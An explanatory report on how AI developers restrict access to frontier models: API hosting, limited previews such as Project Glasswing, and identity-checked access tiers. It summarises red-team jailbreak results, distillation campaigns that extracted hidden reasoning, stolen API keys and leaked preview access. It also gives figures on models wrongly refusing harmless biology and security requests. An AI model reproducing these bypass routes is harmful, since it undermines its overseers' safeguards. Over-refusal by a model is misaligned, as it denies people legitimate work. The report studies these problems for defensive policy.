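OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, but it hosted GPT-3 instead of releasing the weights. It made this change partly for financial reasons and partly because it had found that it could not predict how people would use its models and wanted to be able to revise its decisions.

Shevlane's theory responded to a different problem. He noted that developers had not shared many of the previous year's most capable models at all, so outsiders could neither study nor benefit from them. Researchers who debated "publication norms" mostly asked which information to publish and which to withhold, but he wanted them to ask how people should get access to the technology. Experience with GPT-3 suggested that there was an option between publishing a model and withholding it, since researchers had used the API to study the model's biases and the truthfulness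 of its answers, and OpenAI had begun to let users fine-tune it.

By 2023 developers were releasing generative models in many ways. Large companies tended to keep their most powerful systems closed, while organisations founded on openness published theirs. Solaiman defined her six levels of release to make sense of this variety, and to show the tension between limiting risk and avoiding concentrated power. Structured access became a range of options on a scale from fully closed to fully open.

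That scale describes what a developer makes available, which may not be what people can use. In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman and colleagues argued that the debate had become too narrow, and proposed also asking whether people can afford to run the system, whether they have the skills and software to use it, and whether it does what they need, for example in their own language.

Cost limits who can run DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as it does with Llama 3.1 405B. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running DeepSeek v3 locally required at least $256,000 worth of chips, plus servers. DeepSeek's own API charged at most $0.27 to read a million tokens (words or fragments of words) and $1.10 to write a million, so it was the practical choice for most people. Easy access also helps people with bad intentions, because a simple chat window lets them use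 a model without technical skill.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected partners because it judged that the Mythos models were too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to offer to everyone without new safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable to the public in June because it had become more confident in those safeguards.

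The result resembles staging by size, but is more selective. People who downloaded the small GPT-2 got a weaker model for every task, whereas Fable's users get one only when they trigger a classifier, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in its early data. Those sessions are unevenly spread across fields, though. In autumn 2026 Anthropic still advised professional biologists against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for research, because the safeguards caught so much ordinary work on viruses, toxins and drug design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published that November, invited organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work to apply for Mythos through the company's verification programmes.

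## How well does access through an API keep a capability contained?

Structured access is only as good as the controls around the model. A user may get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, train them away through the provider's fine-tuning service, or collect enough answers to build a copy of the model. A thief may steal the weights or use someone else's account.

### Jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of harmful request, so an attacker doesn't need a new trick for every question. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the best public measurements of how hard these jailbreaks are to find. With the developers' cooperation, AISI's experts posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered prohibited questions about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

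Some models have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's tests, Davies reported that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Hosting a model lets a company add strong safeguards, but some companies have done little to add them, and AISI broke some poorly defended hosted models about as quickly as open-weight ones.

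An ordinary attacker would probably take longer than AISI's testers did. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed and access to its safety monitor's reasoning. It also switched off some enforcement during the tests, whereas a real attacker might lose their account partway through. Even if a model complies, its answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. But once an expert finds a jailbreak, others who hear about it can use it too, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

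Newer models may be harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are refusal rates on OpenAI's own tests, so they don't show how long an expert would need to jailbreak Astra.

OpenAI also relies on real attacks being long. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that jailbreaking each one separately would take a great deal of effort. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a 50-step attack would take nearly 600 attempts on average. That calculation doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak, because the same trick keeps working. OpenAI therefore spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

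Some misuse needs no jailbreak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps whose operators used Claude to play the people that customers thought they were meeting. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed that the customer was paying to talk to a machine. A filter that examines one exchange at a time is unlikely to catch this kind of misuse.

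### Fine-tuning services

When a provider offers fine-tuning, it trains a private version of the model on examples the customer supplies. Those examples could weaken the model's refusals as well as teach it a new skill. AISI warns that fine-tuning APIs may create weaknesses that are difficult to fix. It gives no attack times for these APIs, so a seven-hour jailbreak time does not show that a model is equally robust once customers can fine-tune it.

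The provider can still contain a capability better than a publisher of weights can. It can inspect the training examples, which pass through its servers, and it can filter the new version's answers or delete that version. It has to depend more on those filters if the model's own refusals are no longer reliable.

### Copying a model through its answers

Ordinary API queries can reveal some of a hosted model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The researchers estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack recovered only one layer of many, far short of a usable copy of the model.

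Distillation is meant to reproduce what a model does, and the copy can have entirely different weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes cheap and accurate imitations of embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers for use in search, a much narrower job than a chatbot's.

By 2026 companies were attempting distillation on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic named more developers and gave much higher figures.

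| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

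Detection didn't stop the traffic. According to *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, Anthropic told two US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If the two counts are comparable, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after that period. Anthropic may have traced some earlier traffic to Alibaba only later, but the campaign probably kept growing after the company knew about it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

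These accusations come from Anthropic, a competitor that also uses them to argue for export controls on chips. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The law and policy site Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

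The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers and calls distillation the core of the developers' strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but both came out later that year.

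The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability the copy gained. Anthropic says its own research produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities even if few of the exchanges concern dangerous subjects. Anthropic has not shown how much the exchanges improved Alibaba's models. The US agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, yet AISI and its American counterpart found that K3 trailed the leading US closed models on cybersecurity.

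Anthropic has tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Developers who train on those answers particularly want Claude's internal reasoning, so Claude now gives only a summary of it. One developer sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the full reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts have not been able to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to get the hidden reasoning.

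### Stolen weights and stolen accounts

API controls work only while the weights stay secure. If someone steals the weights, the provider loses as much control as if it had published them, and the public gets none of the benefits of open release.

Companies disclose little about how well they protect their models' weights. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). These precautions are sensible, but listing them doesn't show whether they would stop a skilled intruder.

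In one documented case, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days to try to get access to a pre-release version of Claude. It tried more than a dozen routes. Anthropic says they all failed and that the group never got into Anthropic's own systems. This is mildly reassuring about criminals, but it is little evidence of whether a government would succeed.

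Stealing access is much easier. Customers leave API keys, the codes that identify their software to the provider, in public code, mobile apps and websites. Criminals collect the keys and use or sell them. The provider then bills the victim for the thief's use and logs it as the victim's.

Anthropic reports that extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, mixing requests in with those of the keys' owners. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Other groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes, where a stolen account may carry more permissions than an ordinary one.

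### What a provider can do after a failure

Unlike a publisher of weights, an API provider can still fix a weakness, ban an account, investigate or withdraw the model. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds protections and then tests again.

The records are useful even when the provider can't stop an operation immediately. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch, and it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

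Providers sometimes intervene early enough to limit the harm. Anthropic found that LKM Company, a French advertising agency, was using Claude to write political stories for about 70 fake local news sites. Anthropic removed the account before the sites had attracted much of a real audience, although they had already published at least 8,913 articles.

In other cases, misuse was detected after it had done serious damage. A Russian espionage group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic learned of a pro-Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from an outside investigative group. By then, a radio station was broadcasting the material daily.

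Anthropic chose to publish these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what share of misuse it catches. They do show that detection can take weeks even when the provider holds every request. A provider may also be unable to follow misuse beyond its own service. For example, Anthropic can see someone draft propaganda, but needs outside sources to learn who read it.

### The cost to legitimate users

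Stricter safeguards stop some harmless work. OpenAI tested how its models handled biology requests before any external filters intervened:

| Model | Safe response to severe requests | Safe response to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

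GPT-5.4 had the best safety scores but refused about three in ten harmless requests. GPT-5.5 nearly matched it on severe requests while refusing far fewer harmless ones, so the trade-off between safety and refusing harmless requests isn't fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about one in a hundred harmless requests, with slightly worse safety scores than GPT-5.5. These figures understate how often a provider blocks legitimate work, because the filters also block some of it.

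For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said its cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and it accepted more friction for ordinary users. That figure doesn't measure how much of the blocked activity was innocent. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but through the API the task stops.

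Refusals have been a particular problem for security researchers. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a separate model that rejected far fewer of their requests, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

Defences against distillation could harm customers in subtler ways. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies slightly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without being told, which is harder to notice or appeal than being openly blocked.

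Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. The investigations above were possible because Anthropic kept people's prompts and read some of them. In September Anthropic described internal documents, working passwords and surveillance footage that it had found in requests to Claude. Some of this material came from people who had never chosen to use Claude but had entered it into services run by Moonshot or DeepSeek, which Anthropic says secretly forwarded the requests.

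API access makes misuse harder and often leaves evidence, but it can't guarantee containment. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worth having because they create an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The length of this buffer depends partly on how well other companies protect similar models. When Fable's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempts to extract its hacking skills, Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which they thought were less protected.

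## How do limited previews of frontier models work?

Developers can create an adaptation buffer on purpose by holding a limited preview of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The preview usually comes late in a phased rollout, in which the developer's own staff use the model first, then outside testers, then selected customers, and finally the public.

### From employees to the public

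OpenAI followed much of this sequence with GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous abilities and ways to get harmful answers, and OpenAI used their findings to train the launch version to refuse more requests. Microsoft was running GPT-4 in Bing about five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

In 2026 Anthropic went through similar phases with Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed it.

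| Phase | What it can reveal | What led to the next phase in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves in real work on the company's own systems | Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown software flaws by itself |
| Outside testers | Dangerous abilities and weaknesses that the developer missed | Anthropic added the results to its risk assessment |
| Trusted testers | Whether test results carry over to real software | Partners found flaws in their own products |
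| Limited preview | Problems that appear only when many organisations use the model | Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough |
| General release | New jailbreaks, and harmless requests that the safeguards block | – |

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that an early version would not damage the company's internal systems. Staff began using the model on 24 February.

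Government bodies and other outside groups then tested Mythos Preview for risks involving hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. AISI gave it a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's preview programme, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The test networks had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

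The move from one phase to the next did not depend on a fixed score. Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public after seeing how well the model could hack. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this.

A preview also restricts access only for people outside the company. Anthropic reported that its own staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, so the company benefited from the model, and was exposed to any risks from its behaviour, before most customers were.

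### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and said it did not plan to make its Mythos Preview model generally available. One security flaw the model found had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

Anthropic still lacked safeguards against misuse of these hacking skills and expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it wanted defenders to start repairing important software first.

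The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model only for defence, on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without the source code, secure individual devices and stage attacks on their own systems.

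Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

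During the preview, Anthropic and its partners also found flaws faster than people could verify, report and repair them, a problem that a laboratory test could not have shown. Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, and that each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

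In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were ready. The company had been working on them for months and had planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, so the decision was probably less sudden than it looks from the two announcements.

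Anthropic had some good evidence for the change. Outside hackers, whom it paid for weaknesses they found, spent more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. An external partner tried single harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic accepted that it probably couldn't prevent every such jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

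Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. The US government soon interrupted access to both new models. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into one tier of a verification programme open to other applicants.

### Did defenders get a head start?

Glasswing could give defenders a head start only if Mythos Preview was much better than the models attackers could use, and if defenders then repaired their software before attackers caught up.

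Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it. For exploits, it combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because several comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

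The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations published. The monthly total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos (Epoch AI, *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos*, 2026).

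Those organisations were also spending far more on searching for flaws. Glasswing came with $100 million in credits, and OpenAI was running a similar effort called Daybreak. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

The program curl, which is widely used for transferring data, is a useful comparison because its developers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl's code and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves staff time.

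If that is right, attackers with public models could already find many of these flaws, and restricting access mainly denied them help turning those flaws into working attacks. That still gives defenders a meaningful lead, but a smaller one than the number of discoveries suggests.

Open-source software is the easiest place to check whether defenders used the time well. Anthropic runs its own search for flaws there and reports them to maintainers, the people who look after each project. The Decoder gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November on its public dashboard. The figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

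| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%. But the number of possible flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported also grew, from about 21,400 to about 32,900. In June, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck calculated that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the early pace. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he warned that attackers might find some of the flaws first.

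Some entries in the backlog are not dangerous. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as high or critical.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of repairs, 217, because it uses the status of individual entries in Anthropic's public ledger. That ledger is a poor guide to progress. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic had not updated it between late May and early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

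VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws whose public catalogue entries credit Anthropic. This could mean that the flaws were repaired in time or that attackers had little interest in them.

A patch protects people only after they install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Axios reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows. As more people get models with this ability, users who are slow to update will have less time to install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws.

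In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. At least one company probably had one sooner. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, and by November Anthropic listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%. Each company's models face different tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. OpenAI has reserved unrestricted use of its most cyber-capable models for vetted users, so the higher score doesn't show that attackers had comparable models.

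By then, about seven in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch. Organisations that could repair their own code did much better. Mozilla had fixed its 271 vulnerabilities by May, and companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The head start seems to have helped organisations with their own security staff much more than it helped software projects that depend on volunteers.

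### Who benefited and who had to wait?

Several launch partners sell security products, so early access to Mythos could help them compete. Tanium, another security company in the programme, mentions its testing of Mythos on its *Glasswing* page and invites companies to book a product demonstration. Security researchers outside the programme had to use public models.

The case for choosing large companies is that their software runs on so many machines that a repair to Windows or an Apple device protects people who have never heard of Glasswing. Anthropic also gave qualifying customers some of the tools that partners had used with Mythos, but those customers had to run them with weaker models, so the partners kept an advantage. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, which could at least take the choice of participants away from a company that sells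 to them.

Many small open-source projects received more bug reports than help, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to write patches. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. VulnCheck says the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Anthropic paid six outside firms to check other reports, and maintainers could apply for access to its models through a separate programme. The surge in AI-assisted reports also began before Glasswing. Curl's lead developer was already spending hours a day on them, and many were good. Still, the $4 million in donations was small compared with the $100 million in credits for using the model, given that repair was the bottleneck.

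The preview also skewed heavily American at launch, when all 11 named partners had their headquarters in the United States. The June expansion reached other countries, but ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that Anthropic didn't name those countries or the new partners. Outsiders therefore can't tell which regions remain poorly covered. About 200 organisations had Mythos in June, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

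Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, as they had with GPT-2. Marcus quotes one sceptic who complained that Anthropic was promoting a powerful model that others couldn't evaluate (*What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). Willison (2026) agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is good marketing, but thought the caution was justified (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

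Willison cited Anthropic's own test, in which Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review later supported the claim that Mythos was unusually good at exploiting flaws. Anthropic probably gained a lot of attention from withholding the model, but it also had a sound reason to do so.

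### Leaks from previews

Any tester of a preview can share access to it. In November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put a public link to the tool on Hugging Face. Fortune (2024) reports that they accused OpenAI of "art washing", or using artists to make the product look good. They also objected to doing unpaid work.

OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and testers had no obligation to give feedback, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The public could use Sora for about three hours before OpenAI shut off access, including for testers who had not joined the protest.

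The Mythos leak was quieter and lasted longer. Members of a private Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's online address from what it knew about Anthropic's earlier practices, including details leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did.

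About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the group was still using Mythos regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. It was lucky that the group apparently meant no harm, because an attacker could have used the same route.

The artists wanted attention, so OpenAI learned of their leak almost immediately. People who want to keep their unauthorized access to a preview have every reason to hide it, so finding them depends on the developer noticing unusual use or someone reporting them. But neither group obtained a copy of the weights, so both companies could still cut off access once they discovered the unauthorized use.

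## How do identity checks and access tiers work?

A developer can choose a few hundred organisations for a limited preview by hand, but it needs a standard procedure to admit thousands of strangers. OpenAI and Anthropic both now have one. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work, and the company decides which safeguards to relax for them.

Filters alone can't decide which requests to allow because harmless and harmful ones often look the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". An engineer might send that request to repair a program, and a criminal might send it to plan an attack. The company can block both, help both or find out more about who is asking.

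An identity check stops some malicious people from getting access. It deters others from applying, since whatever they did with the model would be linked to their real identity. If someone passes the check and then misuses the model, the company can ban that person as well as the account, and investigators have a name to start from. A capability that is too risky to offer anonymously may therefore be acceptable to offer to identified users.

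### From banking to biology

Know-your-customer checks come from banks' efforts to prevent money laundering. As Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) explain in *Know Your Scientist*, banks verify each customer's identity, refuse people on government sanctions lists and look more closely at high-risk customers. They also monitor transactions for suspicious patterns. Banks need both identity checks and monitoring because a customer with a valid passport may start laundering money a year later, and the bank has to know who that customer is to report them.

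Feldman and colleagues want to use the same approach for AI tools that design proteins. Filters work badly for these tools because software that compares a design with known pathogens misses new ones, and nobody can reliably predict from a protein's sequence whether it will be harmful. Under their proposal, a university or company would vouch for its researchers and could lose its own access if they misused the tool.

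The tool's host would then compare what researchers did with what they had said they would do. A researcher developing a flu vaccine could generate sequences resembling viral proteins. If someone who had applied to analyse mitochondrial genomes did the same, a person would review the case and decide whether to suspend access.

Banks can share information about suspicious customers through official reporting systems. Someone banned by one AI company may apply to another, so Feldman and colleagues propose a shared list of people and institutions that have lost access. The list would make bans more effective, but it would make mistaken bans much more damaging.

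### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

In April 2025, OpenAI announced identity checks using government documents, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Verified users would face fewer obstacles in security work, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

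In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added more tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organisations. Eight were banks or investment companies, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and most of the others were technology or security companies. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to security work, and smaller specialist firms were among the first recipients.

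The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. It has two tiers above ordinary access, Blue and Red.

| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, controlled vulnerability research |
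| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Individual applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The identity company Persona checks their documents, according to Biometric Update. OpenAI also considers other signs of trustworthiness, such as the condition of the applicant's device.

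Individuals must also log in with a hardware security key, a small device that stores a secret credential and prevents anyone from copying it, so a thief who steals the password still can't log in. The key protects the account after the identity check has connected it to a real person. Biometric Update gave 1 September 2026 as the start date for this rule, though OpenAI set a deadline of 1 October for existing individual members.

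OpenAI reviews an organisation's security work and how it plans to use the model. An administrator then chooses which employees or projects get access. Even approved users get standard safeguards unless they switch on Daybreak's relaxed settings for a request. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires API requests to come from approved internet addresses, which makes a stolen API key less useful.

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Filters can still block or reroute a request from a Red member, and the model itself may refuse.

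### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, which determine what the public can do and what requires approval. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws. Tasks that require approval include writing exploits, searching compiled programs for flaws, and penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission).

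The safeguards on Mythos depend on why Anthropic admitted the user. Members of its Cyber Verification Program get relaxed cybersecurity safeguards but still face the biology restrictions. The Life Sciences Verification Program does the reverse.

This design lets Anthropic train one model and change a customer's access by changing the safeguards. It also lets people measure how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. For version 5.2, the scores on a test of scientific research were closer, at 74.6% and 75.3%, according to Anthropic. The safeguards have a much larger effect on someone who works entirely within a restricted subject.

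Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the same abilities that Mythos users have. OpenAI's specially trained cyber models reduce this problem only a little. An attacker who jailbreaks an ordinary model doesn't get the benefit of the extra training, but the ordinary models are already good at hacking.

The Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to expand it. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

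Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them to take a live selfie.

Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits it to organisations, with up to 75 approved users each. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide recent evidence of client work. Applicants for this tier must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use.

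Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and aircraft software. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Even this tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

The Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. Biologists have good reason to want access, because nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 chosen targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field.

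### How the two companies' terms compare

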